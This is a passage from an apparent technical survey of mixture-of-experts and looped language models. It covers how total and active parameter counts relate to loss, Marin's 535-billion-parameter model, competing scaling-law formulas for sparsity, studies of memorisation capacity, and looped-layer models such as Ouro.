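Including the vocabulary tables in the total parameter count makes little difference in the largest models. In A.X K2, an embedding table and an output table of 163,840 × 7,168 numbers each would add up to 2.3 billion parameters, or 0.3% of the total. LongCat-Flash-Lite is an exception, because 46% of its parameters are in a large embedding table for runs of several tokens. Its active parameter count varies because 128 of its 384 experts are empty, and tokens that select empty experts use less computation.

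Kimi K3 runs 1.8% of its routed experts for each token but uses 3.7% of its parameters, because every token also passes through attention and the shared experts.

Designers have also added experts to enlarge a model without changing its number of active parameters. A.X K2 has 256 routed experts, up from 192 in its predecessor, but still has 33 billion active parameters.

### How Marin chose 535 billion parameters

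Marin is an open research project that publishes its code, data choices and training curves while its models train. Its largest model finished pretraining on November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. The model has 48 layers, each with two shared experts and 384 routed ones that work at half the model's width. It uses quantile balancing with histograms and has no dense layers at the start.

According to Wojdyla, the team first planned a model with 360 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, which was the largest that would fit on one rack of chips if every chip gathered a layer's weights before using them. The team then switched to expert parallelism, in which the experts stay on their own chips and the token vectors move between chips, as in the 2017 system. Because no chip had to gather all the experts any more, the model could grow to 535 billion parameters, about 50% more, with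 the same active size.

The new program's drawback was that it gave each expert a fixed capacity and dropped any assignment beyond it, which happened to 3.4% of the assignments in the main run. If drops were independent, about 24% of tokens would lose at least one of their eight experts in a given layer, but almost none would lose all eight. The two shared experts still process every token. In a design with one expert per token, each dropped assignment would leave a token with no expert. The program used 21.5% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed.

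These measurements show that the larger model was practical to train, but not how much better it was. The team had 768 chips and about 80 days for training, enough for one full run, so there is no 360-billion-parameter model to compare it with. According to Dial, the main consideration was actual speed on the hardware. The team also stayed close to the designs of two earlier mixture models, because both had finished within 1% of their predicted loss without sudden jumps.

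### Doubts about experts as a substitute for width

A dense model can also grow through wider feed-forward blocks, which add hidden units that process every token. Some researchers doubt that experts, which most tokens never reach, are a good replacement. One theoretical reason comes from a 1993 result by Andrew Barron, which Elango and colleagues cite. For a certain class of functions, a network with one hidden layer of u units can achieve an error proportional to 1/u. In a mixture layer, only the hidden units of the experts selected for a token count towards u, so storing more experts does not increase it. In this argument, however, all units are equally useful, while a good router selects the ones that suit the token.

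A model's total parameter count can overstate how much of the model is useful, because some of its experts may contribute almost nothing. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 60 and 180 billion parameters and found that the weights of the experts in the lower layers gradually shrank towards zero. When they switched off all the routed experts in those layers, the quality of the model barely changed. The usual measurements would not have revealed the problem, since training loss, validation loss and load balance had all looked normal. These models ran 8 of 768 experts, or 1.0%, which is sparser than any in the table above. Jin and colleagues also found a way to prevent the shrinking, so using many experts does not inevitably cause it.

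Mixture-of-experts models may also need more varied text than dense models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares the two at the same number of active parameters and reports that mixtures overfit more when the training data repeats. This is consistent with the smaller gains on repeated text in 2017.

The main answer to these doubts is that mixture models have done well against dense ones with the same or less computation. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Marin's Snowball, with 67 billion total and 2 billion active parameters, beat the project's earlier 32-billion-parameter dense model on the tests published with that model. Snowball used a tenth as much training computation as the dense model. It also had twice the total parameters and was trained with a later recipe, so experts may account for only part of the improvement.

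The project also compared its best dense recipe with a mixture model that had 129 billion total and 16 billion active parameters. According to Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, the mixture model was 6.7 times as efficient in theory, but only 3.6 times as fast in practice on the team's chips. Nearly half of the theoretical advantage was lost because the hardware ran the mixture model less efficiently, as in 2017.

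## Scaling laws for total and active parameters

Marin's comparisons involve a few large models that differ in several ways at once. A scaling law instead summarises many smaller training runs in one formula, which predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of training text. For dense models, the usual formula is

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, the second is the loss due to limited text, and e is what would remain without either limit.

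To fit the formula, researchers train models with many combinations of N and D and record the final loss of each. An optimisation program then adjusts the five constants until the predictions are as close as possible to the measured losses. The program usually minimises the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few bad runs have less effect on the fit. The best test is to predict the losses of runs that the fit did not use, preferably larger ones, because scaling laws are meant to predict the losses of models too expensive to train as an experiment.

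In a model with experts, N no longer determines the computation, so the formula needs a third variable. This can be the number of active parameters (N_a), the number of experts, or the sparsity.

### The first law for models with experts

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 transformers, some dense and others with 2 to 512 experts in every second layer. The largest had 200 billion parameters. They compared three routing methods, and one formula described all of them:

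log L = a log N_a + b log E + c log N_a log E + d

E is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off at both ends of the range, and the logarithms are to base 10. For the best routing method, a is −0.082, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009. Because c is positive, adding experts helps less in larger models. Multiplying the number of experts by ten lowers the loss by about 8% in a model with 100 million active parameters and by about 4% in one with 10 billion. The formula predicts no benefit from more experts beyond 937 billion active parameters.

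That cutoff is a long extrapolation, and Clark and colleagues warned that it depends on the amount of training text. They trained every model on 130 billion tokens, regardless of size. Abnar and colleagues recount that Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) attributed part of the diminishing returns to fixing the amount of text and the size of the experts. When both could vary, mixture-of-experts models beat dense models at any training budget. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, is still far below the predicted cutoff.

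The 2022 study also rewrote its formula in terms of computation per token and total parameters. Nearly the same curve then fitted models that ran one, two or four experts per token, so even the first scaling law for these models needed both quantities.

### One model, three values of sparsity

Later studies mostly use sparsity, but its value can vary a great deal with the definition. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* lists a small model that runs 4 of 256 experts and has 764.6 million total parameters, of which 81.8 million are active. Its sparsity is 98.4% when measured by the share of experts that are idle, as Abnar and colleagues do, but 89.3% by the share of parameters that are idle, as in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* divides total experts by active experts, which gives 64. The two percentages are closer in larger models, where the experts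 hold a greater share of the parameters.

### Two formulas with the same terms

Abnar and colleagues add two terms to the dense formula:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

N is now the total number of parameters and S the sparsity. The third term is an effect of sparsity that is the same for models of every size. The fourth is an interaction, which lets the effect of sparsity depend on size. If δ and γ are equal, it depends only on (1 − S) × N, which is roughly the number of active parameters. With the published constants, the formula is

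L = 16,612.5/N^0.5962 + 5,455.67/D^0.3954 + 0.4598 × (1 − S)^0.1666 + 17.26/((1 − S)^0.1603 × N^0.1595) + 0.94

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* uses the same terms with its own definition of S. It also adds g, the width of an ordinary feed-forward block divided by the width of one expert:

L = 8.462/N^0.1048 + 88.32/D^0.2070 + 0.1828/(1 − S)^0.1249 + 0.7123/((1 − S)^0.5567 × N^0.1702 × g^0.9513) + 0.3129

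For a model with 4 billion total parameters and a sparsity of 0.9, trained on 40 billion tokens, the interaction term in the first formula is 17.26/(0.1^0.1603 × (4 × 10⁹)^0.1595) = 17.26/(0.691 × 34.0) = 0.734. The table gives every term for this model and for one with 0.8 billion total parameters and a sparsity of 0.5. Both have roughly 0.4 billion active parameters and are trained on the same text. The second formula uses g = 4.

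| Term | Abnar and colleagues, 0.8 billion, S = 0.5 | Abnar and colleagues, 4 billion, S = 0.9 | *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, 0.8 billion, S = 0.5 | *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, 4 billion, S = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.082 | 0.031 | 0.987 | 0.834 |
| Training tokens | 0.351 | 0.351 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Sparsity | 0.410 | 0.313 | 0.199 | 0.244 |
| Interaction | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
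| Constant | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Predicted loss | 2.52 | 2.37 | 2.07 | 1.97 |

The two studies used different text, so their losses cannot be compared. Within each study, using five times as many total parameters lowers the loss by 0.10 to 0.15 nats with about the same computation.

The formulas attribute this gain to different terms. In the first, the sparsity term falls as the model becomes sparser. In the second, it rises, and the total-parameter term accounts for the whole improvement. The formulas therefore seem to disagree about whether sparsity is harmful in itself. The data cannot settle this because N, S and the number of active parameters are tied together, and a change in one constant can largely cancel a change in another. This makes the sum of the terms much more reliable than the individual terms. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* reports that its runs determine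 only two of its eleven constants, the exponents of D and g.

Even the sum becomes less reliable outside the fitted range. The formula of Abnar and colleagues explains 99% of the variation in the runs used for fitting, but only 68% in held-out runs with 98% of experts idle. If it held for a model with 100 billion total parameters, running a quarter of the experts would give a lower loss than running all of them on the same text. That is hard to believe and probably reflects the choice of runs. The fit used only models of the best size for their compute budget, in which sparsity and the amount of text vary together.

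### The best sparsity for a training budget

To find the best sparsity, Abnar and colleagues trained models at fixed budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOPs, with 0% to 98% of the experts idle. When the total number of parameters could vary freely, sparser models had a lower loss at every budget. As sparsity increased, the best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so part of the improvement comes from training on more text with the same compute.

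When they fixed both the total number of parameters and the training budget, the best sparsity was between the extremes. Up to about 500 million parameters, dense models were best at most budgets. The best sparsity rose with total size and fell with the training budget. (They write in one line of the paper's summary that it rises with the budget, but in both the main analysis and the appendix that it falls.) A likely reason is that once a model of fixed size has trained on enough text, further computation is better used to run more of its parameters.

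*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* covers larger models, with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. At every budget examined, from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the predicted loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the limit of the range, where about 98% of the parameters are inactive. According to the paper, this trend probably does not continue as S approaches 1, where the sparsity terms grow without limit. An optimum appears inside the range only when the analysis includes the cost of running the model on real hardware.

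In the same study, smaller experts (higher g) reduced the measured losses up to g = 4, but at g = 8 the losses levelled off or rose slightly. The study's formula predicts a lower loss for every increase in g.

Neither formula includes how a model divides its computation between experts and attention. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that the best ratio between the two grows as a power of the training budget, with exponent 0.24 × (1 − S)^0.21. A budget ten times larger multiplies the best ratio by about 1.6 if half the experts run, but by only 1.4 if a tenth do. Two models with the same N, S and D can therefore differ in loss if one divides its computation badly.

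### Why total parameters seem to predict loss better

*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* examines which quantities best predict loss, using models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, excluding the vocabulary tables. The models were all trained on the same number of tokens. The paper compares formulas by R², the share of the variation in the logarithm of the loss that a formula explains. E is again the number of experts and K the number that run.

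| Quantities in the formula | R² |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.926 |
| Active parameters | 0.641 |
| Active parameters and E/K | 0.944 |
| Total parameters and E/K | 0.983 |
| Total parameters, E and K | 0.985 |
| Total parameters, active parameters and their interaction | 0.988 |

The first two rows may be weaker evidence than they seem for the strong form of the claim, that loss depends almost entirely on total parameters. R² measures how much of the variation in a particular sample a quantity explains, which depends on how much the researchers varied that quantity. If every model in a sample had the same number of active parameters, that number would explain none of the variation in loss, even if doubling it would greatly improve every model.

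The study's own fitted formula can show how large this effect is:

L ∝ N^−0.052 × E^0.023 × K^−0.018

If E/K is close to N/N_a, this is approximately N^−0.034 × N_a^−0.018, so the exponent on total parameters is about twice the one on active parameters. The next table assumes that this simplified formula is exact and shows the R² that different samples would produce. The spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of each parameter count. In the first three rows, the two counts vary independently.

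| Sample | R² of total parameters alone | R² of active parameters alone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spread | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Total parameters spread twice as widely | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Active parameters spread twice as widely | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Dense models only | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ranking can reverse without any change in how loss depends on the two counts. In the study's sample, the two values add up to more than 1, which is possible only if total and active parameters tended to rise together. Some of the 0.926 for total parameters therefore reflects the effect of active parameters.

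The best formulas use both the total and active parameter counts, some of them indirectly. Total parameters and E/K together nearly determine the active count, so adding it as a third quantity raised R² only from 0.983 to 0.985. The formula with the highest R² uses both counts directly, but they are so closely related that its individual constants are unreliable.

The study recommends making the total parameter count as large as memory allows, then running as many experts per token as the computing budget allows, while giving the model no more experts than necessary. In its tests at several model sizes and amounts of training text, running 8 of 128 experts was consistently better than running 16 of 256 with the same total parameters. A model with more experts has to be narrower or shallower to stay within the same total, which leaves it with fewer active parameters.

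### Whether a model can be too sparse

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, seem to contradict the finding that more sparsity is better. They conclude that a model should run about seven experts per token and that models can be too sparse as well as too dense. Their 446 runs covered models with 133 million to 3.4 billion total parameters and 10 to 50 billion tokens, with checks on models of up to 9 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. If the number of active experts and the share of shared ones are at their best values, their formula simplifies to

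L ≈ 39.7/N^0.238 + 31.1/N_a^0.238 + 0.073 × N_a/N + 27,129/D^0.469 + 1.82

Zhao and colleagues found that running seven experts, including shared ones, was best when total and active parameters were both held constant. Under that constraint, running more experts meant making each one smaller, so the result concerns expert size rather than sparsity. It is consistent with the other studies' finding that splitting experts helps only up to a point. The exact number seems less general than the formula implies, since in the study of design under memory limits, running 8 experts was best in one model and 16 in another.

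The optimal share of active parameters does concern sparsity. For a model with 671 billion total parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives an optimum of 22%, or 148 billion active parameters, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion. However, this result assumes that a model with either number of active parameters trains on the same text, so the denser model uses four times as much computation. Even then, the formula predicts that the denser model would lower the loss by only 0.014 nats, and this prediction extrapolates to a model about 75 times larger than any in the study.

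The same formula predicts a lower loss for sparser models when training compute is fixed instead. Take two models with 3 billion total parameters, one with 300 million active and the other with 900 million. If both train on 50 billion tokens, the denser model's predicted loss is 0.05 nats lower. But with a budget of 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs each, the sparser model can train on 50 billion tokens and the denser one on only 16.7 billion, which makes the denser model's predicted loss 0.12 nats higher.

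When the total parameter count and the budget are both fixed, the formula's predicted loss is lowest at roughly 4% active parameters. This agrees with Abnar and colleagues' finding that the best sparsity lies between the extremes. If the total can grow while active parameters and tokens stay the same, both terms that contain N shrink, and the predicted loss keeps falling. So most of the disagreement comes from what each study keeps constant, not from how it defines sparsity.

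The term 0.073 × N_a/N raises the loss as more of the model becomes active, even with the same text. Zhao and colleagues increased the active share by using fewer, wider experts, which left the router fewer combinations to choose from. They note that loss generally falls if a model runs more experts instead. The penalty therefore applies to their way of increasing the active share, not to active parameters in general.

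They also recommend a lower, more practical share of about 5% to 9%, the point at which activating another 1% of the model lowers the loss by less than 0.005 nats. The share depends on this threshold. For the 671-billion-parameter model it is 5%, but a threshold of 0.001 nats would raise it to 12%.

### What a doubling is worth

The four recent formulas also agree fairly well on the relative value of total and active parameters. The table shows the fall in loss they predict for a model with 4 billion total and about 0.4 billion active parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens. The percentages are calculated from the published constants, with the amount of training text held fixed.

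| Formula | Doubling total parameters, same active | Doubling active parameters, same total |
|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* | 2.0% | 1.2% |

At this size and sparsity, doubling total parameters helps at least as much as doubling active parameters, and it adds very little arithmetic. This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim but contradicts the strong form, under which the last column would be close to zero.

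As a model becomes sparser, doubling its active parameters helps more relative to doubling its total parameters. For a model with 40 million active parameters out of 4 billion, the formula of Zhao and colleagues predicts that doubling the active parameters would lower the loss more than twice as much as doubling the total. In the recurrent models of 2017, which were sparser still, the difference was about sevenfold.

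### A bound based on active parameters

A theoretical result from 2026 gives inactive parameters almost no credit. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an upper limit on the squared error of a mixture model that has learned a smooth function from n examples. Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, the limit is

N_a^(−2p/d) + N_a/n + B × ℓ × K × ln(2.718 × E/K)/n

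Here p measures how smooth the function is, d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary, B is the number of layers and ℓ is the length of the input. The first term is the approximation error, which would remain even with the best parameter values. It falls only when active parameters increase. The other two terms come from learning with limited data. The number of experts, E, appears only in the last term, where a larger E raises the upper limit on the error.

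Another theorem in the paper lets the approximation error fall with the number of experts instead, using the smaller of N_a^(−2p/d) and E^(−2p/d). This would matter only if a model had more experts than active parameters, but real models have hundreds of experts and billions of active parameters.

The actual error can be much smaller than the upper limit. In the paper's experiments with small language models, loss did rise with the routing term when there were at most eight experts for each active one. Above that ratio, adding experts lowered the loss. With four active experts, going from 16 to 64 experts raises K × ln(2.718 × E/K) from 9.5 to 15.1, yet the measured loss fell from 2.73 to 2.37. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes this to experts specialising, which a worst-case analysis does not capture.

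The second term also seems too small. The derivation fixes which experts process an input and counts only their parameters, but different inputs use different experts, and the model has to learn them all. Suppose a layer runs one of 100 experts, and each expert returns a single constant for its own region of the input space. Only one constant is active for any input, but all 100 have to be learned from the data. A limit based on all the experts' parameters would rise with total parameters when data are scarce, which would fit the finding that mixtures overfit more than dense models when training text repeats.

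## What storage buys and what computation buys

A model's loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and the tokens require different abilities. Predicting the year after "The company was founded in" requires a stored date, while predicting the number after "37 × 24 =" requires several steps of computation but few stored facts. Two models with the same average loss can therefore be good at different tasks, and a scaling law for loss cannot show this difference.

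To look for such differences, some researchers add experts and test factual recall and reasoning separately. Others use looped networks, which add computation instead of parameters.

### Measuring stored facts in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a transformer can store by training it on biographies of invented people. A program gives each person a name and draws six facts at random: a gender, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study and an employer. The model can't infer random facts from anything else, so it has to store them. The number of possible combinations is

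2 × (12 × 28 × 200) × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁴

and picking out one of them takes log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴) = 47.6 bits.

The biographies use many different sentences, but only the tokens that state a name or a fact count towards the measurement. If a model predicts all six facts with certainty, its loss on their tokens is zero and it has stored 47.6 bits about that person. If the losses on those tokens add up to 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, it has stored only 33.2. The model also has to learn which names exist. There are 160 million possible names, so a name is worth log₂(1.6 × 10⁸) = 27.25 bits minus the model's loss on it. For N people and P parameters, with both losses in bits,

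bits per parameter = N × (27.25 − name loss + 47.6 − fact loss) / P

Suppose a model has memorised 1 million people perfectly. It still can't predict whose biography comes next, so its loss on a name is log₂(1,000,000) = 19.93 bits, and each name contributes 7.3 bits. Each person then accounts for 54.9 bits, and the whole set accounts for 54.9 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, including the vocabulary tables. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the facts about the million people would take about 27 million parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity was about 1 bit per parameter, so the same facts would take about 55 million. Storing facts therefore takes little computation per token, but a model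 must see each fact many times in training to use its full capacity.

After fine-tuning on questions about half the people, the models could also answer the same questions about the other half, so they could use the facts they had stored. Rounding the parameters from 16 bits to 8 after training did not reduce capacity, so the facts filled about a quarter of the bits in the 8-bit parameters. Rounding to 4 bits more than halved the capacity.

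Ordinary training text is less favourable, because many of its details appear only once. When seven-eighths of the tokens came from biographies of people who rarely reappeared, capacity for the useful facts, each seen 100 times, fell 20-fold. Starting every useful biography with a special token reduced the drop to a factor of two. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting the name of a reliable website at the start of a page could have a similar effect.

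They also estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. This depends on a guess that the roughly 20 billion words in those sources contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much higher estimate from Lu and colleagues, that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

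### Random strings and the size of the constant

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens instead of facts. Each string has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. A model that has learned nothing needs all 704 bits to encode a string. Because the tokens are random, a model can reduce its loss on the training strings only by memorising them. The researchers trained each model on sets of different sizes and took the largest amount it memorised as its capacity.

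With 16-bit parameters, the models stored an average of 3.5 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equal to the full content of about 36,000 strings. Doubling the parameter size to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.8 bits. These figures are lower limits on how much the models can store, because training may not produce the best way to store the strings.

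In a third set-up, with random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 bits per parameter. The ratio depends on the data and the training method, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models keep most of a dense model's storage capacity per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each feed-forward block with 32 experts, so that each token used only 8.8% of the parameters. Capacity per total parameter was 1.3 times lower than in a dense model when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1.5 times lower when it appeared 100 times. With 1,000 appearances, the model with experts could therefore store almost nine times as much as a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

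### Phone books and shortest paths

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason why experts should help more with memory than with reasoning. Its reasoning task is to decide whether two given points in a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines, have a neighbour in common. If the graph has 1,000 other points, the answer depends on which of them are joined to the first given point and which are joined to the second.

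In a one-layer transformer, attention collects this information into a single vector, and the feed-forward block or expert that follows sees nothing else. The proof treats the task as a conversation. One person has a list of the start's neighbours and another has a list of the destination's. To find out whether the lists overlap, they must in the worst case exchange a number of bits proportional to the number of points. The vector has to carry that much information, so

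m × H ≥ c × V / log S

where m is the width, H the number of attention heads, V the number of points, S the length of the input and c a constant. The number of experts does not appear, because no expert can recover information that the vector lacks.

A dense one-layer model of width V can solve the task. A model with K experts and the same total number of parameters has to be narrower by a factor of about √K, so with enough experts it becomes too narrow to solve it. The bound applies equally to a dense model of that smaller width. It also covers only one layer, and a deeper model could collect the information in stages. The bound therefore proves that experts can't replace width in a single layer, but it leaves open whether they can help with reasoning.

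For memorisation, the theory favours experts. The task is to learn an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of n random inputs. A router can divide the inputs about equally among K experts, each of which then memorises roughly n/K labels. Apart from constants and logarithms, this takes

- n/K + K × m active parameters, of which K × m belong to the router
- n + K × m total parameters.

A dense model needs about as many parameters as there are inputs, and it uses all of them for each input. With a billion inputs and a width of 1,000, for example, a model with 1,000 experts would need about 2 million active parameters, compared with a billion in the dense model.

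Jelassi and colleagues tested both predictions on transformers with 12 layers and up to 64 experts, two of which ran on each token. In the memory test, the models learned phone books with 100,000 to 3 million entries, each pairing a five-letter name with an eight-digit number. They measured a model's capacity as the largest phone book for which it gave at least 90% of the numbers correctly. Capacity depended on the total number of parameters outside the vocabulary tables, and models with experts did as well as dense models with the same total.

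In the reasoning test, the models were trained on a million graphs with 50 points and then had to find the shortest path between two points in new graphs. Adding experts did not consistently help, but making the model wider did. The number of active parameters predicted accuracy better than the total number did.

The researchers then trained models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 63 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Models with experts roughly matched dense models of the same total size on five tests of factual knowledge, but did worse on nine tests of common sense and five of mathematics. So the strong form of the claim, that total parameters matter and computation per token hardly does, is close to correct for factual recall but fails for the other tests.

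The mixture models also seemed to memorise more of their mathematics problems. Above about 159 million parameters, the gap between their accuracy on training problems and on new ones was larger than for dense models, although both kinds of model had been trained on each problem only once.

### When more experts lowered mathematics scores

Jelassi and colleagues found that reasoning gained less from experts than factual recall did. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning can even get worse with more experts. They trained 16-layer transformers on 125 billion tokens, varying the width (512, 1,024 or 2,048), the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number of experts run on each token (2 to 16).

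With width and the number of active experts fixed, adding experts lowered the loss on both training and validation text and raised scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, performance improved at first and then declined. Models with more active parameters reached a higher peak before declining.

The best sparsity, which Nakamura and colleagues define as the share of experts that stay idle, depended on the task and the computation per token. For factual questions, sparser models were better at every level of computation. For mathematics, they were better only when few parameters were active. With more active parameters, models that ran a larger share of their experts did best. Models trained mainly on program code showed the same pattern on two programming tests.

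A shortage of training text probably explains part of the decline. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for this amount of text. The model with a width of 1,024 and 256 experts has about 26 billion parameters, so it had fewer than 5 tokens per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues note that with more text, the best design might be sparser even for reasoning. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model trained on about 34 tokens per parameter, so the decline may not affect it.

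Computation mattered too. At the same number of tokens per parameter, models that ran more experts were better at mathematics. When the number of active parameters was held constant, changing the number of active experts made almost no difference, which suggests that the benefit came from the extra computation.

The researchers also tried to repair the sparser models after training. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and, separately, had each model answer every problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised scores, but neither removed the decline. Running more experts than the model had used in training did not reliably help. A model trained with 2 of 128 experts sometimes gave better single answers with 4, but with repeated answers it did best with its original 2.

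### Running the same layers again

In a looped network, each pass through the shared layers starts from the output of the previous one. Four passes through 24 layers take as much arithmetic as 96 separate layers but need only the parameters of 24. *Tying the Loop* (2026) traces the theory behind such models to the claim that many reasoning problems require depth but not necessarily more parameters.

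Kaplan and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in their 2020 study of scaling. Transformers that reused their layers had a slightly lower loss than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but a slightly higher loss for the same amount of computation.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, turned this comparison into a scaling law. Each of their models performs 20 layer computations per token. Two layers at the start and two at the end run once, and a shared block in the middle runs r times. The block has 8 layers when r is 2, 4 when r is 4 and 2 when r is 8, so the computation stays nearly constant while the number of parameters falls. From 116 training runs, they fitted

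L = a/(N_once + r^φ × N_shared)^α + b/D^β + e

where N_once counts the parameters that run once, N_shared those in the loop, and D the training tokens. Neither count includes the vocabulary tables. If φ were 1, running a block again would be as good as adding new layers. If it were 0, repetition would be useless.

The fitted exponent is 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. With four passes, the shared block is equivalent to one with 4^0.46, or about 1.9, times as many parameters, but it takes four times the computation. In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters matches an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an ordinary one with 1 billion.

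The looped model does about 2.4 times as much computation as an ordinary model with the same 410 million parameters, and this helps about as much as adding 40% more parameters. Under the strong form of the claim, the extra computation should have almost no effect. At equal computation, however, separate parameters are clearly better than repeated ones. When each model had the best size for its training budget, models with four passes had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher than ordinary ones. The gap was still 0.06 nats in a pair of runs with about 20 times the largest of those budgets.

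The exponent also depends on the design. Computing gradients for only the last few passes, a common way to save memory, lowered it to 0.38. Carrying several parallel vectors from one pass to the next raised it to 0.65. Most of these scaling studies are small. *Parcae* (2026), which fits scaling laws for a more stable type of looped model, notes that its results cover only small architectures.

### What looping improved

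According to Schwethelm and colleagues' summary of earlier comparisons, looped models trained with the same amount of computation as ordinary models do worse on loss and factual questions but match or beat them on reasoning. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested this difference directly in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), first by repeating Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiment with models of 1 to 40 million parameters. Models that ran their layers four times stored about 2 bits per parameter, the same as models that ran them once.

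The second task was arithmetic with remainders. The model sees an expression such as (a × b) + c and has to give the remainder when the result is divided by 23, without writing any intermediate steps. It needs to store only a small set of arithmetic rules but has to apply them many times. The table shows accuracy on expressions of three lengths.

| Separate layers | Passes | Layer computations | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
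|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Extra passes helped at every size. On the longest expressions, three layers run four times did far better than 12 separate layers, which use the same amount of computation but four times as many parameters. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a looped network has to learn a repeated procedure only once, while separate layers each have to learn it. All the models had the same training budget, so the 12-layer network might have caught up with more training.

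Looping also helped on questions that combine three facts, such as who is the teacher of the instructor of a certain person's supervisor. Models that ran six layers two or four times learned to answer these questions from fewer examples than a model that ran the layers once.

A theorem in the same paper suggests how loops could help with problems of this kind. If each pass joins known connections end to end, the longest path the model can detect doubles with each pass. Finding a path of 16 steps then takes about four passes instead of 16. The construction needs a width of twice the number of points in the graph, so the loops replace depth but not width. It also uses a simplified form of attention, unlike the team's language models.

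Those language models, called Ouro, were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, the larger has 2.6 billion in 48, and both run their layers four times. Training began with eight passes through the layers, but the team reduced the number because of sudden jumps in the loss. After each pass, a small extra network estimates whether the model can stop, which saves computation on easy tokens.

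The next table compares the two models with ordinary Qwen3 models. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, BBH tests several kinds of reasoning, and GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics.

| Model | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, four passes | 67.4% | 71.0% | 78.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.5% | 53.5% | 70.3% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.2% | 71.0% | 72.9% | 59.6% |
| Ouro 2.6B, four passes | 74.6% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 90.9% |
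| Qwen3 8B | 76.6% | 77.7% | 83.1% | 62.3% |

The smaller Ouro model scores lower than Qwen3 4B on MMLU but matches or beats it on the other three tests. This fits the idea that looping improves reasoning more than knowledge. But the models were also trained on different text, and Ouro's last training stage included many questions with worked solutions, which may account for much of its lead on MATH500. With four passes, the 1.4-billion-parameter model does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 5 billion parameters, so it doesn't save computation compared with Qwen3 4B.

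### Experts inside the loop

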